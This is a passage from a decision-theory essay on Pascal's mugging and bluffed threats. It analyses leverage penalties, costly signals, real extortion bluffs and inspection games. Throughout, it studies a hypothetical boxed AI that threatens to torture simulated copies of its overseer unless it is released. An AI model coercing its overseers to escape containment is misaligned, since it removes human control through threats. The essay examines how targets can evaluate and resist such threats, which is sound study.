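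*Pascal's mugging and Bayes* gives a reason to expect the probability to fall fast enough as the number grows. Let f(N) be your probability, before anyone threatens you, that giving a stranger money will save exactly N people. These probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If f never rises as N increases, each of the first N values is at least as large as f(N), so N × f(N) can't be more than 1 either. Hearing the threat can multiply f(N) by at most 1 divided by the chance of hearing it. If you spend your time with philosophers, and one in a hundred would make the threat, that factor is at most 100. So if f fell as 1/N², the threat would become less worrying as N grew.

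The weak point is the assumption that f never rises. Under a simplicity prior it often does, because round numbers are simpler than their neighbours. A critic in the discussion compared the mugger's number to the price of a business, which is more likely to be $1,000,000,000 than $945,234,567. The author answered that the number of victims in a real universe would depend on events there and would probably look random, while people who invent numbers tend to pick round ones. That may be a reason to distrust a claim of exactly a million copies, but a bluffer who knew this could choose a number that looks random, such as 1,037,412.

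The argument also has a gap, because the threatener can claim "at least" N copies. Suppose f falls as 1/N^1.5. The probability of exactly a million copies is then about 4 in 10 billion, which gives an rN of 0.0004. But the probability of a million or more is about 0.0008, which gives 800 when multiplied by a million. To guard against "at least" claims, f has to fall as fast as 1/N².

Your credence can also fall too fast as the promised reward grows. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* imagines a mugger who splits a request for $20 into 2,000 requests for a penny, each with a proportionally smaller reward. If your credence falls faster than the reward rises, you might pay every penny but refuse to hand over $20 for the same total reward. If it falls exactly in proportion, you would either accept both offers or refuse both. The inconsistency is less serious if someone who could pay one small reward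 might be unable to pay 2,000 of them, since you would then have reason to grow more suspicious with each request.

Hiller and Hasan's Pascal tries a proportional rule, giving the mugger a probability of less than one in x million of delivering x days of bliss, for any x. The mugger then introduces his boss, who will have 2^x other people repeat any promise of x days. This makes Pascal's expected gain infinite, so he puts 2^x into his formula too. The mugger complains that Pascal is just changing his probabilities to protect his wallet. The complaint is fair unless something about people who make threats explains why credence should fall as the number grows.

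### Why large numbers attract bluffers

Incentives are part of that explanation, since only runners have to run the copies they claim. Suppose the supply of potential bluffers is unlimited and all targets follow the self-indication assumption. If rN were above 1/3 for some number of copies N, targets would always yield to claims of that number, and bluffers would start making them until rN fell to about 1/3. Bluffing alone would therefore make r fall as 1/N, with about 3,000 bluffers for every runner with 1,000 copies and about 3 million for every runner with a million copies, all claiming the same number as the runner.

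But bluffing alone can lower r far enough only if there are a great many liars. The worked case has only 900 non-runners and 100 runners, so if every runner can afford a million copies, bluffing can't push r below 0.1 for that claim. The rest of the fall has to come from limits on how many copies runners can afford. A target that knew the cost of a copy could dismiss a claim of more than 5 million copies from any threatener that only wanted the prize.

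A target that doesn't know what a simulation costs to run has to estimate how many threateners could run each number of copies. If only a tenth of those that can run N copies can run ten times as many, r falls as 1/N. If a third can, r falls only about as fast as 1/√N, and the threatener gains by exaggerating.

This works for threateners with ordinary computers, but it doesn't deal with the small chance that the threatener is outside our universe and has practically unlimited computing power. Suppose the target puts the probability that the threatener is such a being and that the claim is true at 1 in 10^20. This probability stays the same however large N gets, because a trillion copies are no harder for such a being to run than ten. A claim of 10^20 copies then brings rN up to 1, and the target yields.

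Hiller and Hasan reply that the mugger's demand is evidence that he lacks such powers. A being that could hand out quadrillions of happy days would have little reason to want Pascal's wallet, so a mugging is much more likely to come from someone who can't. If it is a thousand times more likely, the likelihood ratio is 0.001, and the chance of 1 in 10^20 becomes 1 in 10^23. This is a good reason to believe the mugger less, but he can offset it by adding three zeros to the number of days he promises. The argument would work against any number he might name only if the ratio kept falling as the number grew.

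The point has less force against the AI in Armstrong's story, which at least wants something valuable, its freedom. But it is odd that an AI able to simulate 10^20 people would be stuck in one box, and the more copies it claims to run, the odder this becomes.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested another explanation in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post, which was to assume that whether huge numbers of people get hurt has little to do with what any one person claims to control. Yudkowsky saw why this might be true. If 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over one another's lives, so hardly any of them can be in the position the mugger says you are in.

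Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, described a leverage penalty, which lowers a claim's probability in proportion to the number of people whose fate is at stake. If at most ten people can be solely responsible for what happens to a group of N, and each person's fate can be decided this way at most ten times, then the chance that a randomly chosen person controls the fate of N others is at most 100/N. Suppose a story with a thousand victims would otherwise deserve a probability of one in a million. Leaving out the factor of 100, the penalty reduces that probability to one in a billion, so the expected number of deaths is one millionth. It is still one millionth with a googol victims, because the probability falls by the same factor as the number of victims rises.

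But the penalty seems to make you ignore overwhelming evidence. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and you refuse because the prior probability is one in a googolplex. He then tears open the sky to reveal a giant image of himself at a keyboard, beside the button that will save them. You still refuse, because overcoming such a low prior would require about a googol bits of evidence, far more than a brain could take in.

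Later a colleague shows you some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. You reject them because they imply that our descendants could create a googolplex people, which would mean that everyone alive today could prevent those lives.

Yudkowsky's partial answer is that you can act on the evidence without believing the mugger. Suppose you thought there was less than a one in a billion chance of seeing the sky open that day, and the mugger's story would explain it. Seeing it then multiplies the probability of his story by at least a billion, from 1/N to at least a billion/N. Multiplying that by N lives gives at least a billion expected lives saved, so you pay. The result would be the same if he had offered to save far more people, because N cancels out and only the strength of the evidence matters.

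A penalised claim can also become believable if the number isn't too large. About 100 billion humans have ever lived, and Yudkowsky supposes that our actions might determine whether 10^80 future lives happen. The prior probability of being in that position is around 10^−68, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Your eyes send your brain about a megabit every second, and what you see fits being an early human far better than being almost anyone else. The same reasoning answers the objection in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* that the penalty would make it absurdly unlikely that humanity could do anything about global warming.

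Yudkowsky found his own answer "a bit suspicious", because you would hand over the money while remaining almost certain that it would do no good. He thought that if he ever saw the sky open, he would conclude that he had set the prior wrong. He admitted that this is logically incoherent, but argued that people with limited computing power can't foresee everything their assumptions imply. He would revise the prior only if the mugger produced the evidence, not if the mugger just asked him to imagine it.

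The leverage penalty isn't enough alone, either. If you give a probability of exactly 1/N to every offer to save N people, each offer is worth one expected life, so paying a mugger who asks for only a penny would still be a very good deal. Adding up that one life over every possible N also gives an infinite total. Yudkowsky therefore combined the penalty with the simplicity prior so that the total would converge. He saw no better candidate but still called the problem "wide-open".

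### Whether the penalty applies to copies

If the mugger's story were true, you would be in a tiny minority, as one person with power over N others. In a simulation threat, the copies are in the same position as the target, so if the AI really is running a million copies of Dave, he shouldn't be surprised to be reading its message. He can't object that he is unlikely to have so much power, because the AI says he is probably one of the people in its power.

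If the claim is true, Elga's indifference principle gives Dave only a 1 in 1,000,001 chance of being the original. The same reasoning that leads a mugger's target to doubt the mugger's story leads Dave to think he is a copy if the claim is true, but gives him no reason to doubt the claim.

The penalty may still help Dave if he is worried about the copies, depending on whom his choice affects. Suppose the original's refusal would condemn all the copies. Under the self-sampling assumption, with only Dave and the copies as observers, the chance that the claim is true and he is the original is r/(N + 1). His refusal would then condemn N people, so the expected number condemned is rN/(N + 1), slightly less than r. Here the penalty cancels the effect of the large number, as it does in the mugging.

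In Armstrong's version, each copy that refuses condemns only itself. Dave's chance of being a copy is also rN/(N + 1), which again hardly depends on N. But copies that match Dave exactly will presumably do whatever he does. If he therefore thinks of himself as choosing for all of them, N people are at stake whether he is the original or a copy. Everyone who reads the message can say the same, so this power is not rare and carries no penalty. The expected number of victims is rN, which grows without limit unless r falls for some other reason.

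The self-indication assumption removes the leverage penalty even from the original mugging, just as it cancels the doomsday argument. So the targets most frightened by large numbers of copies can't use the penalty as a defense.

A threatener can avoid the penalty in other ways. Michael Vassar, another participant in the 2007 discussion, suggested a mugger who threatens to create a factory farm with an even larger number of pigs. You know you aren't a pig, so it is harder to argue that you should have expected to be one of the victims. Someone else suggested that the mugger could tell all the victims that they were victims, so anyone who hadn't been told would know they weren't among them.

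The threatener could also keep N the same and increase the length of the torture. If a thousand years gives H = 400 and the loss is proportional to time, a billion years gives H = 400 million, and the target should yield whenever r is above 1 in 4 million. An argument about how many people share a position doesn't apply to how long one of them will suffer. The target can still point out that a billion years of torture takes more computing than a thousand, so fewer threateners could carry it out.

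### Opposite threats, limits and cut-offs

The usual objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, including some who would punish belief. Dave could likewise imagine someone who is simulating him to see whether he can resist an AI, and who will torture any copy that lets it out. If this is as likely as the AI's threat and involves as many copies, the two cancel, and the threat gives him no reason to let the AI out.

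Yudkowsky denies that the two possibilities would cancel exactly, because the mugger's words must make it at least slightly more likely that he will do what he says than that he will do the opposite. A slight difference multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 is still enormous. Small differences matter even with a million copies. If Dave gives a probability of 0.0001 to the AI's threat and 0.00009 to the opposite one, the difference of 0.00001 amounts to ten expected victims. If he cares about all the copies, he can safely refuse only when the two probabilities are within about 1 in 4 million of each other.

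Hiller and Hasan defend the reply by pointing out that the mugger makes Pascal think about the wonderful things that might follow from giving up the wallet, but not about the equally strange and wonderful things that might follow from keeping it. Pascal has no reason to expect more from giving it up than from keeping it. They agree that he shouldn't ignore a small probability when he can see that his choice affects it. For example, if he worries that the mugger will knock him out, he should step back.

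This is convincing when the claim comes from a visitor from the Seventh Dimension, about whom Pascal knows nothing. It is less convincing in Dave's case, because he is talking to a real AI with a known motive and can only guess that someone is testing his resistance.

Another option is to limit how much any outcome can matter. In the worked case, with r = 0.1 and Y = 100, a target that cares about the copies can refuse only if it values all of them together at less than 1,000. If each copy counts for 400, a million people in torture are then no worse than two and a half. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* adds that an immortal being with such a limit might one day reach it and then have no reason to do anything. The limit would have to be low enough to protect the being from muggers but high enough that it doesn't give up early.

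Vassar suggested counting any number of identical lives as one, a limit that suits copies better. Torturing identical copies of Dave would then be a loss of 400, however many the AI claimed, and with r = 0.1 the expected loss from refusing would be 40. But if the AI tortured each copy differently, their lives would no longer be identical. The rule also doesn't change how likely Dave is to be one of the copies.

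The target could also treat very small probabilities as zero. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* shows how to exploit a friend who ignores any probability of 1/20 or less. You roll a twenty-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, you pay him a penny, and if it lands on 20, he pays you a "bazillion" dollars. He thinks he can't lose, so he will play until you own everything he has. If his cut-off is lower, you can use a die with more sides. Hiller and Hasan's mugger adds that any danger can be divided into chances small enough to ignore, such as the chance that he will knock you out in one particular quadrillionth of a second.

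Ignoring probabilities below one in a billion would protect Dave from wizards, but it wouldn't help him in the worked example, where r is at least 0.1. If he follows the self-indication assumption, a claim of just four copies is enough to make him yield.

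## Evidence a bluffer could not easily produce

If every non-runner bluffs, the target in the worked case starts with a credence of 0.1 and should yield if its credence exceeds 0.25. Its odds would have to rise from 1:9 to just over 1:3, so evidence with a likelihood ratio just over 3 would change its decision. (This applies to a target that doesn't let the number of copies raise its credence. A target that follows the self-indication assumption would already have yielded.) That ratio is modest, but the threatener chooses what to show, and a bluffer will imitate any demonstration if it expects the gain to outweigh the effort.

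### When a signal separates runners from bluffers

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard account of when imitation fails. An employer is hiring from two groups of workers and can't tell them apart. Workers in the weaker group are worth 1 each to the employer, and those in the stronger group are worth 2. Anyone can get an education, but each unit of it costs a weaker worker 1 and a stronger worker only 1/2, counting time and effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

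The education raises any worker's pay by 1. It costs a weaker worker y*, so they gain from it only if y* is below 1. It costs a stronger worker y*/2, so they gain if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly. At 1.5, for example, a weaker worker who got the education would end up with 0.5 instead of 1, and a stronger one with 1.25 instead of 1. Studying makes nobody in this example more productive, and the education works as a signal only because it costs the stronger workers less. Spence points out that if it cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

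A threatener who is really running copies of the target can't prove it just by destroying a lot of resources. Suppose the target yields to any threatener who destroys some of its own resources in front of it, and yielding is worth 1,000 to the threatener. A bluffer gains if it destroys less than 1,000. A runner that uses 200 to run its copies gains only if it destroys less than 800, so only a bluffer would gain by destroying 900. If the runner wanted the copies anyway, the 200 doesn't count against the threat and both have a limit of 1,000, but there is still no amount that only a runner would gain by destroying.

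Wasteful spending can be more informative between states. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to make a threat credible. Leaders can sink costs, for instance by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands, for instance by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning. Sinking costs can work because a state that would fight usually cares more about the prize and so will spend more to get it. That reason doesn't apply to a runner and a bluffer, who both want the same 1,000.

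In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. He found it puzzling that real leaders sometimes bluff. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) offers one explanation. Mobilizing troops costs money but also improves the chance of winning a war, so it both sinks costs and ties hands, and in Slantchev's model this makes bluffing possible. Buying computers is similar. It costs the threatener money now and makes running copies cheaper later, but a bluffer could buy the computers and never run any copies.

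*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of cost. The sender pays instalment costs later whatever happens, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. The sender pays reducible costs up front but can recover them by carrying out the threat. Keeping a million copies running is an instalment cost, but a threatener can stop paying it without anyone noticing. A deposit that the threatener gets back only if it punishes the copies would be a reducible cost, but whoever held the deposit would need some way to find out whether the copies had been punished.

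Quek also ran experiments on which signals people believe. For three of the four kinds, a low cost made a threat no more credible than no cost, while a high cost made it much more credible. Only reducible costs helped even when they were low. These results concern what people find convincing, and a target impressed by expense in general would also be impressed by the bonfire.

A threatener that commits itself to punishing the copies addresses a different doubt, which is whether it would follow through. This works only if the target can see the commitment, for instance by reading the threatener's program. Even then there may be no copies to punish, so seeing the commitment would leave p unchanged and raise H, the expected loss from refusing a true threat. If the target had put the chance of punishment at 0.4, certainty would raise H from 400 to 1,000 and lower the threshold for yielding from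 0.25 to 0.1, which is the target's current p. Proof of a commitment could therefore matter as much as proof of the copies.

### What each demonstration is worth

In the worked case, p = 0.1 is the product of three probabilities: 0.5 that the threatener can make copies, 0.5 that it runs them and 0.4 that they are conscious. If the threatener proves only that it can make copies, the first probability becomes 1 and p rises to 0.2. The target's odds then go from 1:9 to 1:4, a likelihood ratio of 2.25.

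No proof of ability can do better than this, because bluffers can have the ability too. The target would lose 80 on average by refusing and 100 by yielding, so it should still refuse. But proof that a million detailed simulations are running would raise the credence to 0.4, a ratio of 6. The target should then yield, even though it still doubts that the simulations are conscious.

The result depends on the target's view of consciousness. Someone who puts that probability at 0.6 instead of 0.4 starts at 0.15 and rises to 0.3 with proof of ability alone, which is enough to make yielding the better choice.

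Four kinds of demonstration seem open to a threatener like Dave's AI. The ratios below are estimates that follow from the worked case.

| What the threatener shows | What it supports | Cheapest way to fake the larger claim | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private facts about Dave | It has information about him | Read leaked files or old e-mails | 1 to 1.5 |
| Correct predictions of his replies | It has a good model of him | Run one simulation, at 0.0002 | 1.5 to 2.25 |
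| A conversation with one of his copies | It can make at least one convincing copy | Run one copy, or a good imitation | up to 2.25 |
| Hard calculations done on demand | It has powerful hardware | Use the same hardware and run no copies | 1 to 1.5 |

The figure of 1.5 comes from splitting ability into two parts, because a threatener needs both information about Dave and the hardware to use it. If each part has a probability of about 0.71, the probability of having both is about 0.5. Proof of one part leaves the other at 0.71, so the credence rises only to 0.71 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 0.14.

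**Private facts.** If the AI mentions the name of Dave's childhood dog, it may have found the name in an old e-mail. Dave learns more if he chooses the questions himself. Suppose he asks about five things that he has never told anyone or written down, and a guesser would get each one right a fifth of the time. A guesser would get all five right once in 3,125 attempts, while a threatener with a full record of his memories would nearly always do so. Five right answers would make it nearly certain that the AI has his memories. But a bluffer might also have that record without having used it to make a copy of him.

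For a fair test of the AI's predictions, it has to seal each one before Dave types, perhaps by printing it into an envelope that he opens afterwards. The replies also have to be hard to guess. Most people would answer the threat with something like "Prove it", so correctly predicting that would be weak evidence. Suppose a rough model of Dave would get each of his replies right 40% of the time and a detailed simulation 98% of the time. Each correct prediction then favours the detailed simulation by a factor of 2.45, and five in a row favour it by a factor of about 88.

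That is strong evidence that the AI has a good model of Dave, but almost none about how many copies there are. Identical copies would all type the same reply, so a million would predict no better than one. If the copies varied a little, the AI could run a thousand and estimate to within about three percentage points what share would give a particular reply. Running a million would narrow this to about a tenth of a point, but Dave gives only one reply, so he could never notice the improvement.

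A bluffer that could predict your replies would spend 0.0002 on running one copy of you for a chance of winning 1,000. Predictions also don't show that anything is conscious, since an unconscious model that produced the same replies would pass the test.

If the prediction came from a single conscious simulation whose experience exactly matched Dave's, then under Elga's principle he should assign a probability of 1/2 to being that simulation. But an AI that ran the simulation only to make a prediction has no reason to torture him.

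As a small demonstration, the AI might let Dave talk to a copy of himself. A language model trained on his e-mails could probably imitate him for a few minutes, so he should ask the copy his five questions. If it passes, the AI has at least one working copy of Dave, or something that functions like one. Asking to speak to copy number 483,112 would not show that there are that many, because a bluffer could start a single copy and give it that number. If the copy begs him to open the box, that does not show it is conscious, because an unconscious imitation would produce the same words.

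**Computing capacity.** Some puzzles take an enormous amount of calculation to solve, but anyone can check the answer quickly. If the AI solves one in a minute, it has either a lot of hardware or a shortcut that Dave doesn't know about. Spence's condition fails here because the puzzle is easier for a bluffer, which has its whole machine free, than for a runner, which has to take computing time away from its copies. If Dave knew the size of the machine and the puzzle took all of it, he could conclude that no copies were running during that minute.

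The threatener could combine several of these demonstrations. Memories and hardware together would establish its ability, which brings the ratio to 2.25. The separate ratios can't be multiplied to get a higher figure, because the demonstrations are all evidence for the same claim.

The AI could fake a successful prediction inside a simulation, but it needs a working model of Dave to show one to the original. Because it controls what a copy sees, it could wait for the simulated Dave to type, write its "prediction" afterwards and make the envelope look sealed. But the copies are supposed to have the same experiences as the original Dave, so if they see a successful prediction, he must see one too.

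The target can learn more from a missing demonstration than from a successful one. Suppose nine in ten runners and four in ten bluffers would pass the memory test. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. A failure, or a refusal to try, has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.6, or 1/6, which lowers the target's credence from 0.1 to about 0.02. A runner has good reason to offer such a test, since the copies it spent 200 on are useless to it if nobody believes they exist.

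### Extortion by e-mail

There are no records of simulation threats to learn from, but many criminals make threats that take little effort and that the victim can't easily check. These cases are only analogies, though they show what bluffers offer as evidence and how people respond.

In a "sextortion" e-mail, a stranger claims to have hacked the recipient's computer and filmed them visiting pornographic websites. The stranger threatens to send the video to everyone the recipient knows unless the recipient pays in Bitcoin. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti, 2019) studies 4.3 million such e-mails that a spam filter intercepted in late 2018 and early 2019, and describes the scheme as based on a false threat.

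About half of the e-mails attempted the private-facts demonstration by quoting what was supposed to be the recipient's password. The researchers searched 21 public data leaks for a random sample of these passwords and found about 51% of them. A sender who had never hacked anyone could copy those from a file, so quoting a password barely distinguishes a hacker from a bluffer. The researchers expected a password to make the threat more convincing, and were surprised that the spammers didn't ask for more money when they quoted one.

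Paquet-Clouston and colleagues traced between 2,252 and 2,346 payments, worth at least $1.3 million, over 11 months. They couldn't calculate what share of recipients paid, because the e-mails in their sample never arrived. But spammers can rent a network of hijacked computers for about $10,000 per 100 million messages, or a hundredth of a cent each. Since the average payment was about $577, a spammer breaks even if one recipient in 5.8 million pays.

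This is the ratio m/G from the model of bluffing with a small cost, in which targets yield just often enough for bluffers to break even. The researchers estimated that renting the computers for 11 months would have cost $110,000, about a twelfth of the spammers' revenue. If that estimate is right, people paid about 12 times as often as they would have in the model.

Such profits encourage more of these threats. *Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases* (2023) traced another 2,599 transactions linked to sextortion spam between January 2019 and July 2023, with payments typically under 1,000 euros. The UK's national reporting service for suspicious e-mails received 133 reports of these threats in February 2025 and more than 2,924 in March, according to Wrotham Parish Council's *Action Fraud Alert* (2025). Hackers who actually had to film their victims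 would struggle to increase their threats 22-fold in a month, as bluffers can.

Even a blackmailer who has intimate images may not carry out the threat. The Knysna-Plett Herald (2026), a South African newspaper, reported an analysis of sextortion cases in which only 1.4% of victims said that their images were distributed. Some of the others had presumably paid, so the figure doesn't show how many blackmailers would have distributed the images if the victim had refused.

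### A borrowed name

In March 2016, businesses began receiving e-mails from a group that called itself the Armada Collective. The group threatened to overwhelm their websites with traffic (a denial-of-service attack) unless they paid 10 to 50 bitcoins, then worth about $4,600 to $23,000. In *Empty DDoS Threats*, Prince (2016) reported that more than 100 existing and potential customers of his company, Cloudflare, had received the threat. Nearly all the targets he knew of had refused to pay, yet neither Cloudflare nor the other security firms he consulted had seen a single attack by the group.

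The bluff still brought in more than $100,000 from victims, according to an analyst at Chainalysis, a company that traces Bitcoin payments. At the prices the group was asking, 5 to 22 payments would have added up to that amount.

The group's Bitcoin addresses revealed that it had no way to spare victims who paid. It had told several victims to send the same amount to the same address in the same period, and since the payments were anonymous, it couldn't have known who had paid. That would be a reason not to pay even if the group had been capable of an attack. In a simulation threat, the same kind of evidence would count against the claim that yielding makes a difference. Dave can't use this test, because an AI would certainly know whether he had let it out.

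An earlier Armada Collective had carried out its threats until it went quiet in November 2015, and police arrested its suspected members the following January. The bluffers' e-mails told victims to look the name up on Google, so they relied on a reputation the first group had earned by attacking people. The first group had claimed it could send 500 gigabits of traffic per second, although security firms never saw more than 60. The bluffers claimed they could send twice as much as the first group had claimed, but they never sent any traffic.

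A secret code word is harder for an impostor to use than a name. During the conflict in Northern Ireland, the IRA gave recognized code words with its telephone warnings so that the police could tell them from hoaxes. But a code word only identifies the caller, who could still use it to report a bomb that didn't exist. It is also credible only because real bombs followed earlier calls that used the same word, and a party that has never publicly carried out a simulation threat has no such record.

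### False claims of stolen data

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. Many gangs now also claim to have stolen the files and threaten to publish them. The victim can see that its files are encrypted but often can't tell whether anyone has copied them.

Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023), in *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks*, examined 452 attacks reported to the Dutch police or to a company that helps victims recover. They believed that the criminals had stolen data in 49.6% of cases, usually because log files showed it or because the data later appeared online. In the other 50.4% they couldn't tell, even with hindsight. Some gangs had stolen data and told the victim, some had stolen it and kept quiet, and some apparently lied. The rate of bluffing can't be calculated from these figures, because any of the unresolved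 cases may have involved a theft.

Overall, 27.8% of victims paid. Among the cases that the researchers could classify with some confidence, 37.5% paid when data had been stolen and 28.9% when it hadn't. Initial ransom demands averaged about 3 million euros with a theft and under half a million without one. A gang that has stolen nothing therefore has a good reason to lie, and the study's model implies that criminals will probably claim a theft whether or not there was one.

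Meurs and colleagues describe six of the cases in detail. In four, the criminals said they had taken data but gave no evidence, and the victims didn't believe them. Two of these victims paid anyway because they had no adequate backups. The criminals never published any data from the four, so the victims were probably right. In the other two cases, the criminals produced a list of the files. One victim saw that the list included customers' data and paid to keep it private, although it had backups. The other saw that the files were unimportant and refused to pay, and the criminals then published them.

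A list of files is weak evidence of theft, because an intruder can copy the list without copying the files. Sharing the list can also backfire, as it did with the last victim, by showing the target how little they have to lose. Even a threatener who isn't bluffing therefore has a reason to withhold evidence, so silence is slightly weaker evidence of a bluff. An AI that let Dave talk to a copy of himself would run the same risk if the copy was unconvincing.

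Some gangs have invented the whole attack. According to GuidePoint Security (2026), a group called 0APT began listing companies as victims on its website on January 28, 2026, and named more than 200 within about a week. It had left no ransom notes, encrypted no files and contacted nobody. Halcyon (2026), another security company, found that 0APT's downloads of "stolen data" were either empty files or endless streams of random data. A rival gang, KryBit, later leaked 0APT's internal records, which Halcyon took as confirmation that 0APT had invented all 190 or more victims.

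The random data is a clever fake because it looks like a large archive to anyone who begins to download it, yet takes no work to produce. The number of claimed victims was less persuasive. Researchers quoted by Computer Weekly said that established gangs usually spread out their announcements and provide proof, because proof helps them negotiate. But a long list isn't always a bluff, since Cl0p, which really has robbed many companies, also publishes its victims in bulk.

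The 0APT claims affected even companies that paid nothing. Intel 471 (2026) reported that some had started emergency investigations after seeing their names on the site. The companies may not have been the main audience, because 0APT asked criminals who wanted to join it for a "security bond" of one bitcoin. CybersecAsia pointed out that a group called Mogilevich had used the same trick in 2024 and later confessed to cheating other criminals out of about $85,000. A threatener may want someone other than its target to believe it, so the target can't always tell from the demand alone what a bluff would gain.

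In a "virtual kidnapping", the bluffer fakes the hostage. The caller claims to be holding a family's relative and plays a recording of someone crying or, these days, an imitation of the relative's voice. The relative is at work or school and knows nothing about it. The family can expose the fraud by phoning the relative, or by asking the "hostage" something only the real person would know. Dave's five questions to his copy are a test of the second kind, but he has no equivalent of the phone call to check whether the copies exist.

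### Base rates, and where the analogy breaks down

Millions of sextortion e-mails, more than 100 threats from the second Armada Collective and about 200 claims by 0APT produced no known case in which the threatener could do what it claimed. These figures don't show that an easily made threat is almost certainly a bluff, because they count messages, whereas p is the share of *threateners* that are runners. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues found that a single entity probably controlled the money from most of the sextortion campaigns. Its millions of e-mails are strong evidence about that entity but very weak evidence about the next stranger who makes a threat. The 0APT claims likewise all came from one liar.

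Counting groups instead of messages gives more mixed results. The two groups called Armada Collective made the same kind of demand, but only one attacked. Prince warned that several other groups active in 2016 did carry out their threats. Bluffs also get more attention because they make good stories, so a list of famous ones isn't a fair sample.

Bluffing seems to be more common when a threat takes little work to make and when the threatener has little reputation to lose. The sextortion spammers only had to send an e-mail, whereas ransomware gangs have to break into a network and encrypt it first, and in just under half of the Dutch cases the researchers believed that the gangs had also stolen files. GuidePoint Security concluded from its own cases that small, new gangs are much more likely than established ones to deceive their victims or to demand money a second time. Dave's AI only has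 to type and has no earlier threats to be judged by, so it looks more like the spammers on both counts. This is a reason to set p low, but not a way to calculate it.

Criminals have also carried out real denial-of-service attacks and data thefts, so a company that receives a threat can check how often similar threats turned out to be true. Nobody is known to have made a conscious copy of a person, so the probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 used to calculate p can't come from a record of past cases, and even a thousand exposed e-mail hoaxes wouldn't supply one.

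Events also eventually proved most of the criminals' threats true or false. The deadline passed without an attack, the data appeared online, or a rival leaked the gang's records. The closest cases to Dave's are the Dutch ones in which nobody ever found out whether the criminals had taken anything. Even those victims could search their own logs for signs of theft, just as 0APT's supposed victims could see that their files weren't encrypted, but in a simulation threat all the evidence is on the threatener's machine.

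## How better checking changes the amount of bluffing

The target may be able to check some of the evidence on the threatener's machine. Dave could hire an expert to examine the AI's processors, or spend an evening questioning one of his supposed copies. The check might expose a bluff, and the prospect of it might deter some threateners from bluffing. Whether it deters them depends mainly on how reliable the check is and what an exposed bluffer has to lose.

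### The inspection game

Game theorists call this an inspection game. For example, drivers decide whether to speed, and the police decide whether to watch the road. Watching is a waste of time if nobody speeds, but without it everyone speeds. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) allows for an inspector who looks and still misses the offence. The game then has a single equilibrium, in which some people break the rules and the inspector looks some of the time.

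Suppose a check costs the target k = 10 and exposes a bluff with probability d = 0.5. It never exposes a runner. (Copies will check too, but the runner controls what they see and can make sure they find nothing wrong.) If the check exposes a bluff, the target refuses and has lost only the 10. Otherwise it yields. Let q be the share of claims that are bluffs, and suppose again that the number of copies doesn't raise the target's credence. Its average losses are:

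| Response | Average loss | Loss when q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yield at once | Y | 100 |
| Check, and yield unless the check exposes a bluff | k + (1 − qd)Y | 100 |
| Refuse at once | (1 − q)H | 320 |

Yielding at once and checking first are equally good when qdY = k, so

q = k/(dY) = 10/(0.5 × 100) = 0.2.

The share of bluffs settles at this level. If it were lower, checking would lose targets more than it saved them, so they would yield to everybody and more non-runners would bluff. If it were higher, targets would check every claim. A bluffer would then have an even chance of winning G = 1,000 or losing L = 3,000, and many bluffers would give up. The loss might come from the laboratory deleting an AI that it catches lying.

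Non-runners must also be indifferent between bluffing and staying silent. If targets check with probability v, a bluffer's average gain is (1 − vd)G − vdL. Setting this to zero gives

v = G/(d(G + L)) = 1,000/(0.5 × 4,000) = 0.5.

Out of 1,000 possible threateners, 100 are runners. If they make four fifths of the claims, there are 125 claims in all, and only 25 of the 900 non-runners bluff. That is about 3%, compared with a third when nobody could check. A better or cheaper check reduces the number further:

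| Cost of a check (k) | Chance of exposing a bluff (d) | Share of claims that are bluffs (q) | Bluffers among 900 non-runners | Share of claims that targets check (v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no check available | | 0.75 | 300 | |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 12 or 13 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.50 |

When the price of a check falls from 10 to 1, bluffing almost disappears, even though targets don't check any more often. At the lower price, checking is worthwhile even if very few claims are bluffs, so bluffers have to be rarer before targets will yield without checking. With d = 0.5, a target would never pay more than 37.5 for a check, so a check priced above that has no effect and there would still be 300 bluffers.

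A target that receives a claim still loses 100 on average, as it did when checking was impossible. But the number of claims has fallen from 400 to 125, so all the targets together lose 12,500 instead of 40,000. Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, found the same thing in a richer model, where a sender makes a claim about a number and the receiver can pay to find out whether it is a lie. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, the cost of checking uses up everything the receiver gains by catching liars, so the whole benefit comes from people who would have lied but decided not to.

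### Heavier penalties and weaker checks

The bluffer's penalty L doesn't appear in the formula for q. If L rises from 3,000 to 30,000, a fifth of claims are still bluffs, and only the share of claims that targets check changes, falling from half to about 6%. A heavier penalty would deter bluffers if targets kept checking as often, but targets have no reason to.

In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) call this the central paradox of law enforcement. They trace the game to the political scientist George Tsebelis, who used it to illustrate the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", the mistake of treating an opponent who adapts to you as a fixed risk. A driver who asks how likely the police are to catch him forgets that the answer depends on how many people speed.

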